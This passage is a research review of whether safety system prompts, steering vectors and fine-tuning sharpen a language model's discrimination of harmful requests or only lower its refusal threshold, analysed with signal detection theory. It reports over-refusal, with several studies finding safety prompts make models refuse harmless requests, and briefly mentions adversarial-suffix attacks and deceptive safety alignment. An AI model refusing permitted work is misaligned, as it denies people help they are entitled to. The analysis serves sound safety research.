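# Input-independent shifts as evidence that a safety intervention is shallow

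## What it means to move every input the same way

An input-independent shift is a change that an intervention on a language model makes by the same amount and in the same direction for every input. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can change how a finished model behaves by placing a safety instruction ahead of the user's message, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, or training it further on chosen examples. If the model then refuses more requests for dangerous help, it may have become better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones.

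Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, pose this question for safety instructions: do they improve discrimination between unsafe and safe requests, or only raise the model's willingness to refuse? The less flattering answer is a blanket prior, a general tendency toward one response that the intervention adds before the model weighs the content of the input. A content-sensitive change, by contrast, has a size or direction that depends on the relevant content, such as whether a request is harmful. A uniform push looks like good evidence of a blanket prior, and so of a shallow intervention. ("Shallow" in this sense concerns the model's grasp of content. Safety researchers also use the word for training that alters only the first few tokens of an answer, which is a separate matter.)

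If an intervention has the same effect on a request for a bomb recipe as on a request for a bread recipe, then its effect does not depend on the difference between bombs and bread. Whether this inference holds depends on where we measure the effect. A shift can be uniform in a model's hidden states, in the log-odds of a response, or in the refusal rate, and uniformity in one does not guarantee uniformity in the others.

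### Understanding as separation

An experiment can test a model's understanding of harmfulness if understanding is defined as the extent to which the model's responses separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An intervention improves understanding in this sense if it increases that separation, but not if it only makes the model refuse more across the board.

Philosophers use the word "understanding" more broadly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. If she takes understanding to be a grasp of causes, she might check whether the model's outputs track what an intervention on the disease would change. On other accounts, she would check whether the model still succeeds when the case varies, whether the diagnosis fits what the model says about complications and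 treatment, or whether the model has compressed its cases into a rule. A discrimination test measures none of these. A model could sort a benchmark's harmful requests from its harmless ones by vocabulary alone, and, as Queloz and Beckmann point out, success on benchmarks is compatible with heavy reliance on shortcuts.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, had earlier sorted the understanding of language models into three tiers: concepts, facts about the state of the world, and principles that unify facts. The separation test is closest to the tier of concepts, where a model forms an internal representation that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. Their example is a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which activates for images of the bridge and references to it in different languages,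 and activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. When experimenters held it at ten times its normal maximum and a user asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The representation discriminates well when the input controls it, but forcing it to one value on every input removes that discrimination.

### How the interventions work

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result to it. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations, or its hidden state, and many features of the text correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. The model compares a token's query vector with the key vectors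 of other tokens, then mixes their value vectors, giving more weight to closer matches.

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to set rules, such as an instruction to refuse requests that may enable harm. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and affects the user's tokens only through attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) analyzes a similar method, prefix-tuning, which puts learned vectors, instead of written words, ahead of the input. The prefix rescales what attention would have produced without it and adds vectors that depend on each token's query. Its share of attention shrinks as the input gets longer. Attention therefore doesn't force a system prompt to add the same vector everywhere, so a uniform shift would be an empirical finding about the model and the prompt.

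A steering vector, in the narrow sense, adds the same shift to the hidden state for every prompt. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as h' = h + αv, where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the fixed vector and α sets its strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" more broadly, for activation changes that may depend on h.

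Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two narrow matrices, A and B. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes the resulting weights as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is much smaller than the width of the layer. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns those into a full-width vector. The product BA is fixed after training, but the layer multiplies it by the input, so what it adds to the activations differs from one input to the next.

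### Three grades of input dependence

Write z for the activation that enters a layer. The interventions differ in how much of their effect can vary with z:

- A steering vector adds v. Neither its direction nor its size depends on z.
- A rank-one weight update adds b(a·z). The direction b is fixed, while the dot product a·z sets the size and the sign. An input with a·z = 2 moves by 2b, and an input with a·z = −1 moves by b in the opposite direction.
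- A general weight update ΔW adds ΔWz, which can point in a different direction for each input.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-one LoRA as "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight". That weight can carry a lot of information. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-one updates throughout the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The updates closed 73 to 90 percent of the gap between the original model and a full fine-tune on three reasoning benchmarks. Each of the 448 updates computes one such weight per token, and some of these weights rise for recognizable content, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with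 TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) also explains that the vectors a and b of a rank-one update are unique up to scale and sign, so an investigator can ask which inputs the update responds to. At higher ranks, many different pairs of matrices A and B produce the same update.

An update with a fixed direction can therefore still depend on the input's content. If a aligned with a direction that encodes harmfulness, a rank-one update could push harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. But if a·z is nearly equal for all inputs, the update behaves like a steering vector.

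Researchers measure the activation difference, which is the changed model's activations minus the original model's on the same input. Adila and colleagues treat this difference as an "oracle", since adding it to the original model's hidden state reproduces the fine-tuned one exactly. One can therefore describe any fine-tuning run as a set of activation shifts, if the shifts can vary from input to input. To get a usable steering vector, Kunda and colleagues instead use the same shift for every input. They approximate the effect of a weight update on the hidden state and average it over a sample of inputs. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the spread of the inputs and with how fast the effect changes from one input to another, so it is tight only where the effect was already close to uniform.

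The three grades describe a change at the point where it enters the model, and later layers can make a constant shift uneven. Meral and colleagues, whose subject is image generators, work this out for one attention unit in which image tokens attend to both text and image. Let m be the share of attention that an image token with query q gives to the text, and let every text key move by the same vector δ. With everything else in the comparison fixed, the new share m' satisfies

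m'/(1 − m') = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√d),

where d is the length of the query. The vector δ is the same for every prompt, but q is not, and the same δ can raise one token's attention to the text and lower another's.

### A blanket prior in log-odds

At the level of behavior the natural scale is the log-odds, or logit: the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. An intervention adds a blanket prior in this sense if, for every request x,

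logit p'(refuse|x) = logit p(refuse|x) + k,

where p is the probability before the intervention, p' the probability after it, and k a constant. The word "prior" comes from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a conclusion equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Adding k is what a change of prior would do while the evidence from the request kept its old weight.

The same shift in log-odds changes the refusal rate by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting rate. With k = 2, a request that the model refused 1 percent of the time goes to about 7 percent, one at 50 percent goes to 88, and one at 95 percent goes to a little over 99. Anyone looking at raw refusal rates would see a strong effect on borderline requests and almost none on flagrant ones, and might mistake this for judgment by the model.

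A content-sensitive change needs a further term:

logit p'(refuse|x) = logit p(refuse|x) + k + m·harm(x),

with harm(x) equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. (This m is a new constant, unrelated to the attention share.) A positive m widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests and a negative m narrows it. Nothing prevents an intervention from having a large k and a positive m at once. A term that tracked something else, say the length of the request or the presence of alarming words, would make the change depend on the input without making it sensitive to harm.

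*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that accept pictures as well as text, estimates k by counting flips. It divides the number of requests that switch from answer to refusal when the condition changes by the number that switch from refusal to answer, after adding 0.5 to each count, and takes the logarithm. If the model samples its answers independently and the blanket formula holds, the expected ratio of the two counts is exp(k), however likely the model was to refuse each request beforehand. Harmful and harmless requests should then give the same estimate, apart from chance variation.

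### Separating sensitivity from the criterion

The more common tool is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusal, the signal is harm, and the evidence is how harmful a request appears to the model. The evidence varies from request to request, forming one bell curve for harmless requests and another for harmful ones. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers, so a lower c means more refusal overall.

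Both quantities come from two observable rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Refusing harmless requests is also known as over-refusal. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations: z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2.

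Take a model that refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones, and change it in two different ways:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 |
| Blanket push of one unit | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 |
| Better discrimination | 0.98 | 0.16 | 3 | −0.5 |

The blanket push moves z(H) and z(F) up by one unit each. Harmful refusals rise by 14 percentage points and harmless refusals by 34, but the push is the same for both, so the larger rise does not show that it targets harmless requests. A benchmark containing only harmful requests could not distinguish the blanket push from the better discrimination, since H is 0.98 in both cases. The criterion c also drops in the bottom row, so a lower c does not indicate a blanket prior without also checking d'.

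Dong and colleagues also use a logistic version of this model, which expresses it in terms of log-odds. When the amount of evidence for saying yes is known for each question, the log-odds of a yes equal a slope times the difference between the evidence and a crossing point. The slope corresponds to sensitivity and the crossing point to the criterion. Adding k to the log-odds doesn't change the slope but lowers the crossing point by k divided by the slope.

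The z scale and the log-odds scale agree nearly but not exactly. With the same starting rates, H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, adding 1.66 to both log-odds raises F to 0.50 and H to 0.965, and d' falls from 2 to about 1.8. An equal shift in z would have raised H to 0.98 and left d' at 2. A small drop in d' is therefore compatible with a shift that is exactly uniform in log-odds.

A more serious worry is that the two bell curves may not be equally wide, as the usual formula for d' assumes. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives the example of an observer whose signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve and whose true sensitivity, on a measure that allows for the difference, is 1.18. The usual formula gives a d' of 1.33 with a strict criterion and 0.67 with a lenient one, even though only the criterion has changed.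 A single pair of H and F is not enough to detect the problem, because estimating the two widths takes several pairs at different criteria.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted curves of unequal width to three language models answering factual questions and found the signal curve wider in all 42 conditions tested. That study used the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence, so the result may not hold for refusal. If it does, a prompt that only makes a model more willing to refuse will appear to reduce its discrimination, and a real improvement could leave d' unchanged.

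### Why hidden states can mislead

A model that refuses more often may register every request as more dangerous, or it may register the same danger and apply a lower bar for refusing. The refusals would be identical, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two. Similarly, after long exposure to a happy face, people judge a neutral face to be sad. The face may look different to them, or they may have moved the boundary between "happy" and "sad". *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (Witthoft, Sha and colleagues, 2018) uses response times to tell these explanations apart. In a model, activations offer a way to do this, which is one reason to measure shifts in hidden states.

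The size of a shift in hidden states can be a poor guide to its importance, though. In an invented example, the hidden state has two coordinates, and an intervention shifts it by (3, 1) for harmful requests and (3, −1) for harmless ones, with equally many of each. The average shift is (3, 0), whose squared length is 9, and each individual shift has squared length 10, so the average accounts for 9/10 of the mean squared length. The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The intervention looks overwhelmingly uniform by either measure.

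Now suppose that refusal depends only on the second coordinate. Harmful requests move one unit toward refusal and harmless requests move one unit away from it. The uniform nine tenths has no effect on refusal, so the entire behavioral effect depends on the input. If refusal depended only on the first coordinate instead, the same two shifts would move harmful and harmless requests equally far in the same direction.

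Something close to this happened in an image generator that Meral and colleagues studied, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) had made better at rendering requested words inside pictures. Adding the average activation change from this training to the original model recovered 21.5 percent of the improvement. Constant vectors fitted to match the trained model's output recovered 94.4 percent, and they kept 96 percent of that gain after the researchers removed their component along the average change. Most of the improvement therefore came from other directions. This shows that an average can miss the direction that matters for behavior, but the fitted vectors are also the same for every prompt, so the case doesn't show that the intervention has to depend on the input.

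## Safety prompts that move harmful and harmless questions together

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the idea that a safety prompt pushes a model toward refusal but adds little new judgment, in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They proposed two hypotheses for why a safety prompt makes a chat model refuse harmful questions that it would otherwise answer. The first is that models distinguish harmful from harmless questions poorly, and the prompt helps them recognize harm. The second is that models already recognize harm but fail to refuse, and the prompt makes refusal more likely. In their simplest forms, the first hypothesis predicts a higher d' and the second predicts the same d' with a lower c.

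To keep the models from telling harmful questions from harmless ones by format or length, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped any pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, inspected the rest by hand and sampled questions of similar length. This left 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively. Eight open chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three safety prompts. These were the official LLaMA-2 prompt (the "default" prompt), a shortened version of it, and the official Mistral prompt.

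### What the hidden states showed

For each question, the researchers recorded the top-layer hidden state of the last input token, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. They then plotted each model's hidden states along the first two principal components, the two perpendicular directions along which the states vary most.

Without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate clusters that a straight line could divide. The three safety prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions and did not visibly widen the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a line between refused and answered questions, and took the perpendicular to it as the direction of increasing refusal. The movements usually had some component along this direction, most noticeably for harmful questions. They therefore rejected their first hypothesis,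 that safety prompts help the model tell harmful questions from harmless ones, and accepted their second, that the prompts move questions toward refusal.

The evidence for separability is good, since each pair shares a verb and a format. The evidence that prompts do not improve recognition is weaker. If a line already separates nearly all the questions, a prompt has little room to do better, and harder questions might have given a different result. The comparison was also made by eye, on two dimensions. Those two account for 54 percent of the variance in vicuna's hidden states but only 23 percent in codellama's. (The next four dimensions showed no improvement either.)

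The study also did not find a strictly input-independent shift. "Similar directions" allows for differences in angle and length, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the movement was common to all questions. Later descriptions can be stronger than the finding. For example, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) write in *The Safety Operator* that the prompts "uniformly shift" both kinds of question along a refusal direction. That direction is also partly circular, because Zheng and colleagues fitted it to points with and without safety prompts. Since the prompts raised refusal, the fitted direction would tend to line up with whatever movement they caused.

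### Checking the claim against the refusal counts

The same study reports how often each model refused, which allows a behavioral test. It doesn't give d' or c, so the values below are calculated from its published percentages for the default prompt. H is the percentage of harmful questions that the model never answered harmfully in 20 tries, and F is the percentage of harmless questions that it refused at least once. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, the calculation uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to the total of 100.

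| Model | H, no prompt → default | F, no prompt → default | Change in z(H) | Change in z(F) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 100 → 100 | 4 → 21 | 0 | +0.90 | 4.3 → 3.4 |
| codellama-instruct | 96 → 99 | 6 → 20 | +0.47 | +0.69 | 3.2 → 3.0 |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 79 → 95 | 1 → 8 | +0.81 | +0.80 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| orca-2 | 46 → 98 | 0 → 4 | +2.06 | +0.88 | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 35 → 80 | 0 → 5 | +1.21 | +0.98 | 2.2 → 2.4 |
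| mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 73 → 100 | 0 → 2 | +1.97 | +0.62 | 3.2 → 4.5 |
| openchat-3.5 | 33 → 88 | 0 → 2 | +1.59 | +0.62 | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 42 → 97 | 0 → 1 | +2.02 | +0.41 | 2.4 → 4.0 |

F rises in all eight models, as the second hypothesis predicts. Vicuna's results fit a blanket push almost perfectly, since z(H) and z(F) rise by the same amount and d' stays at 3.0. Across individual responses, 2,000 for each kind of question, the log-odds of refusal also rise by about 2.2 for both harmful and harmless questions. The fit is this close partly by luck, because with 100 questions of each kind, each d' for Vicuna has a standard error of about 0.3, and its d' with the Mistral prompt is 3.5.

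Orca-2's d' rises from 2.5 to 3.7, but this doesn't show that the prompt made its refusals more discriminating. Without a prompt, orca-2 refused none of the 100 harmless questions, and the correction turns zero refusals into a z of −2.58 however rare refusal really was. If the true rate was about one in 12,000, which a sample of 100 can't rule out, d' would not have changed. The same problem affects all five models whose d' rises, since none of them refused a harmless question without a prompt. The fall in llama-2-chat's d' doesn't show that the prompt damaged its discrimination either, because the model refused every harmful question even without a prompt, so only its refusal rate on harmless questions could rise.

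The two rates also measure refusal differently. For harmless questions, the researchers counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot". For harmful questions, they counted any answer that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labeled safe. A model that replied to a harmful question with bland advice about being honest would therefore count as refusing. If the prompt encouraged such replies, H would rise even if the model didn't decline to answer more often.

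These counts support a general rise in refusal, but only vicuna's clearly support an equal shift toward refusal on harmful and harmless questions. For the five models at the floor, the counts could reflect either the same shift on both kinds of question or a real improvement in telling the two apart.

### Training a prompt to push in two directions

If the model already distinguishes harmful from harmless questions, a better prompt would push the two kinds in different directions. Zheng and colleagues built such a prompt with their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). DRO leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that the model would normally look up for each token. Training starts from the embeddings of an ordinary written prompt and can adjust them in much smaller steps than replacing a word would allow.

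DRO first compresses the hidden state x to its first four principal components, g(x), and fits a refusal score to the observed refusal rates:

f(x) = w·g(x) + b.

The vector w is the refusal direction. Let x₀ be a question's hidden state under the original prompt and x' its hidden state under the trained one. The change in refusal score is Δ = f(x') − f(x₀), and the main loss for that question is

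L = −l log σ(Δ) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. With Δ = 2, a harmful question has a loss of 0.13 and a harmless one a loss of 2.13. Lowering the loss therefore means moving harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it.

If every question moves by the same Δ, this loss, summed over one harmful and one harmless question, is log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + log(1 + e^Δ), which is smallest at Δ = 0. With equal numbers of each kind, the trained prompt can therefore achieve a lower loss than the original only by moving harmful and harmless questions differently.

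The full method adds two terms. One has the same form but uses a classifier fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal. The other penalizes movement outside the four components, to protect the information the model needs to write a good answer.

Zheng and colleagues trained on their 200 questions and tested on two benchmarks of harmful requests with different wording, as well as 100 new harmless "How to" questions. Averaged over the eight models, the results for the default prompt were:

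| | No prompt | Default prompt | After DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful compliance, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Harmful compliance, AdvBench with an adversarial suffix | 54.1% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

Over-refusal also fell, from 7.1 percent of the new harmless questions under the default prompt to 2.0 percent after DRO. Llama-2-chat's rate was 1 percent without a prompt, 19 percent with the default one, and 5 percent after DRO. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the average win rate against an older OpenAI model was 62.5 percent before DRO and 63.5 percent after.

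A shift that is the same for every request cannot raise refusal of harmful requests while lowering refusal of harmless ones, so the trained prompt's effect must depend on the request's content. The trained embeddings stayed very close to their starting values. When the researchers replaced each embedding with its nearest real token, 18 of the 24 trained prompts exactly reproduced the original text. Small adjustments to an ordinary written prompt were therefore enough to make its effect depend on content.

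It is less clear that DRO gave the models a better grasp of harm. Their weights didn't change, and their hidden states already separated harmful from harmless questions. Without the refusal term but with the harmfulness term, compliance on AdvBench was 10.0 percent, barely below the 10.3 percent with the written prompt. With the refusal term but without the harmfulness term, it was 0.5 percent. DRO therefore seems to reduce compliance with harmful requests by connecting a distinction the models already made to the decision to refuse. This fits later evidence, including from *HARC* (2026), that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.

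It also complicates the definition of understanding as separation, because a model with a low d' for refusal may either fail to recognize harm or recognize it and not act on it.

### Newer models

Dherin and colleagues, most of them at Google, came closest to repeating the experiment. They tested Gemma 3 1B, a small model from 2025, on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that had played no part in training. The safety instruction was a single sentence telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also ran a version of DRO with a weight, ρ, on the harmless half of the loss. *PsychoSafe* (2026) offers a second comparison on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, which answered 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe. In this table, d' and c are again recalculated from published rates:

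| Model and prompt | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no prompt | 73.5% | 11.6% | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B, written prompt | 86.2% | 19.6% | 1.9 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, DRO with ρ = 5 | 91.1% | 10.7% | 2.6 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, written prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.5 | −0.04 |

None of these rates is near 0 or 100 percent, so they avoid the worst problem with the 2024 counts. In both models, the written prompt lowers the criterion by 0.4 to 0.5 and raises d' by less than 0.2. This is close to a uniform shift toward refusal, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same general pattern across 13 models. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), safety prompts for models that take images raised refusal of harmless requests, to 43.7 percent in one test of Qwen3-VL, while their gains on harmful requests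 were limited and inconsistent.

DRO's advantage carried over to Gemma, though the row in the table overstates it because Dherin and colleagues reported the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) that did best on the test requests for each value of ρ. Of the 137 checkpoints that beat the written prompt on both rates during development, 88 still did so on the test. With ρ = 0, the loss no longer penalizes refusing harmless requests, so a blanket push toward refusal becomes worthwhile. The model then complied with 0.2 percent of harmful requests but refused 61.5 percent of harmless ones.

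The same researchers designed another training objective, which also produced prompts that lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. It strengthens the instruction's effect on the hidden state for harmful requests and weakens it for harmless ones. Its best result with trained embeddings was 10.0 percent harmful compliance and 15.6 percent over-refusal. This was a smaller gain than DRO's, but 10 of its 11 promising checkpoints held up on the test. The objective also worked to some extent with readable text added to the instruction, where 31 of 65 held up. So content-sensitivity does not depend on DRO's particular loss, or entirely on embeddings that can't be written as text.

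The evidence from hidden states is more mixed. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters with and without system prompts. By their measure, safety prompts noticeably changed the representations in only 7.3 percent of layers, compared with 50.3 percent for persona prompts. But in the 14 models where they checked, a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the activation difference at any layer with at least 85 percent accuracy.

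The measure, centered kernel alignment, subtracts the average activation over a query's tokens before comparing, so adding one vector to every token leaves the score at exactly 1, however large the vector is. A uniform shift would therefore produce a near-perfect score, which means the score doesn't show that safety prompts do very little. It also doesn't show whether harmful and harmless requests move alike, because the score would be just as high if each query shifted differently, as long as all the tokens within a query moved together. The queries were also general ones, not divided into harmful and harmless sets.

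A more direct measurement suggests that the answer depends on the model. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) measured how far a safety instruction moved the hidden states of three vision-language models along a refusal direction. In Qwen3-VL, the hidden states moved progressively toward refusal from the middle layers onward when the model went on to abstain, and stayed closer to their original path when it answered. In Phi-3-Vision, the two groups largely overlapped. Qwen3-VL's shift therefore varies with the input, but it may not track harm, because the cases were grouped by whether the model abstained and not by whether the request was harmful.

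The finding that models distinguish harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt also has limits. Zheng and colleagues note that their questions were clearly harmful or harmless, while real requests can be hard even for people to judge. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studied harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Some middle layers separated these from harmful requests, but the two became increasingly entangled in deeper layers, where Zheng and colleagues took their measurements.

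*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. It found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in the last layer at the reasoning stage and separated much more clearly just before the final answer. A safety prompt might therefore have more room to improve recognition of harmful prompts during the reasoning than it had on the plain questions of 2024.

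## System prompts and a blank image, measured by threshold and discrimination

Zheng and colleagues compared three safety prompts with similar aims, so their result might not extend to prompts with other aims. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts and tested them on 13 models, changing only the prompt within each model. They split the changes in refusal into changes in d', which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c, the threshold for refusing.

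### Seventy-two prompts on the same requests

The prompts fall into eight families. Answer prompts favor direct help, and Refuse prompts favor preventing harm. Clarify prompts encourage questions about unclear requests, Evidence prompts discourage guessing, and Safe Help prompts encourage limited help or a safe alternative. Hierarchy prompts encourage following higher-ranking instructions, Source Isolation prompts encourage ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text, and Transform prompts encourage treating supplied text as material to work on.

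Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt only names the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt also specifies when the priority applies. An explicit prompt with a fallback also gives instructions for uncertain cases.

Ten models with downloadable weights answered 850 requests under every prompt. The requests were 400 harmful ones from HarmBench, a test of harmful compliance, and all 450 from XSTest, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but sound unsafe. The three commercial models (GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

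Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared. This is the variation associated with a factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains:

| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d' |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Prompt clarity | .188 | .014 |

The average c fell from .553 under Answer prompts to .302 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts. For a model with a d' of 2.37, close to the average in the study, this change would raise refusal of harmful requests from 74 to 81 percent and of harmless ones from 4 to 7 percent.

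Prompt family had a smaller effect on discrimination than on threshold. Average d' was 2.46 for Answer prompts and 2.25 for Evidence prompts. This gap of 0.21 corresponds to moving z(H) up by about 0.1 and z(F) down by about 0.1, while the gap in c between Refuse and Answer prompts moves both by 0.25 in the same direction. The differences in d' also varied in direction across models. Prompt families therefore mostly moved harmful and harmless requests together, with some change in discrimination.

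Making the prompts clearer lowered c but left d' nearly unchanged. Vague prompts had a c of .506, explicit prompts .435, and explicit prompts with a fallback .363, while the corresponding d' values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. Some of the fallback prompts describe the distinction that d' measures. One Refuse prompt, for example, tells the model to refuse clear harmful intent but not harmless analysis that mentions unsafe content. Across the eight families, adding such detail did not reliably improve discrimination.

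However, the clearer prompts also mention refusal more often, so clarity itself may not have lowered c. None of the vague prompts uses the word "refuse", while the fallback versions in seven of the eight families include an instruction to refuse or decline something.

This analysis leaves out the condition without a system prompt, so it compares prompts only with one another. In *PsychoSafe*, a safety prompt slightly raised the d' of Qwen3.5-27B compared with no prompt. The paper also tested a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. With that instruction, the model refused 63.0 percent of unsafe requests and 12.4 percent of safe ones (d' = 1.5, c = 0.41). With the safety prompt, d' was also 1.5, but c was lower, at −0.04. The model refused nearly twice as many safe requests with the safety prompt as with the plain instruction, even though the safety prompt told it not to treat harmless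 questions on sensitive topics as dangerous.

### How much depends on the model

The choice of model affected discrimination far more than any prompt did. Among the ten models that answered all 850 requests, the average d' ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B.

A comparison of 21 models also suggests that they differ in discrimination (d') as well as in willingness to refuse (c). If they differed only in c, models that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03).

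Changes to the model itself can also improve d', so the measure can detect more than shifts in c. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied it to AI agents that should carry out some tasks and abstain from others. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and c also rose, which in this test means a greater tendency to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d' rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76.

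The three commercial models add little evidence about system prompts, because the 28 requests that all 13 models answered include only 8 unsafe ones, too few to estimate a hit rate well. The main result holds in the ten fully tested models alone, where prompt family had an effect of .360 on c and .063 on d', and clarity had almost no effect on d' (.002).

### What a refusal count leaves out

The d' in this study describes refusals, and a model may recognize harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model's hidden states along a harmfulness direction could make it interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

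The refusal count also treats every response other than a refusal as full compliance, even when the model answers a harmful request by asking what the information is for or offering a safe alternative. Suppose a model refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones, for a d' of 2.0. A new prompt then turns some of the refusals into safe alternatives, so the model refuses only 70 percent of harmful requests. Its d' drops to 1.5, although it gives no more harmful help than before.

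To study more than refusal, Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort about 2.4 million responses into six types. The responses included answers to 2,520 items from IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions. The table shows how often each type occurred under the prompt family that encourages it and under the other families.

| Response | Other families | Matching family |
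|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Clarifying question | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Safe help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Keeping to higher-ranking instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Treating outside text as data | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The largest change, 15 percentage points, is in clarifying questions, which the analysis of d' and c does not distinguish from compliance. d' was also lower for Clarify prompts (2.28) than for Answer prompts (2.46). Part of that gap could come from models responding with clarifying questions to harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

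The judging model saw only the response and not the request, so its labels can't be used to tell whether a question or an alternative was appropriate. Some labels are also unreliable. A human rater checked 105 responses from the commercial models and agreed with the automated label on 72. Agreement was high for clarification, at 14 of 15, but the judging model recognized only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater considered safe help. It labeled most of the others as compliance. The rise in clarifying questions is therefore better established than the rise in safe help.

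### An image that contains nothing

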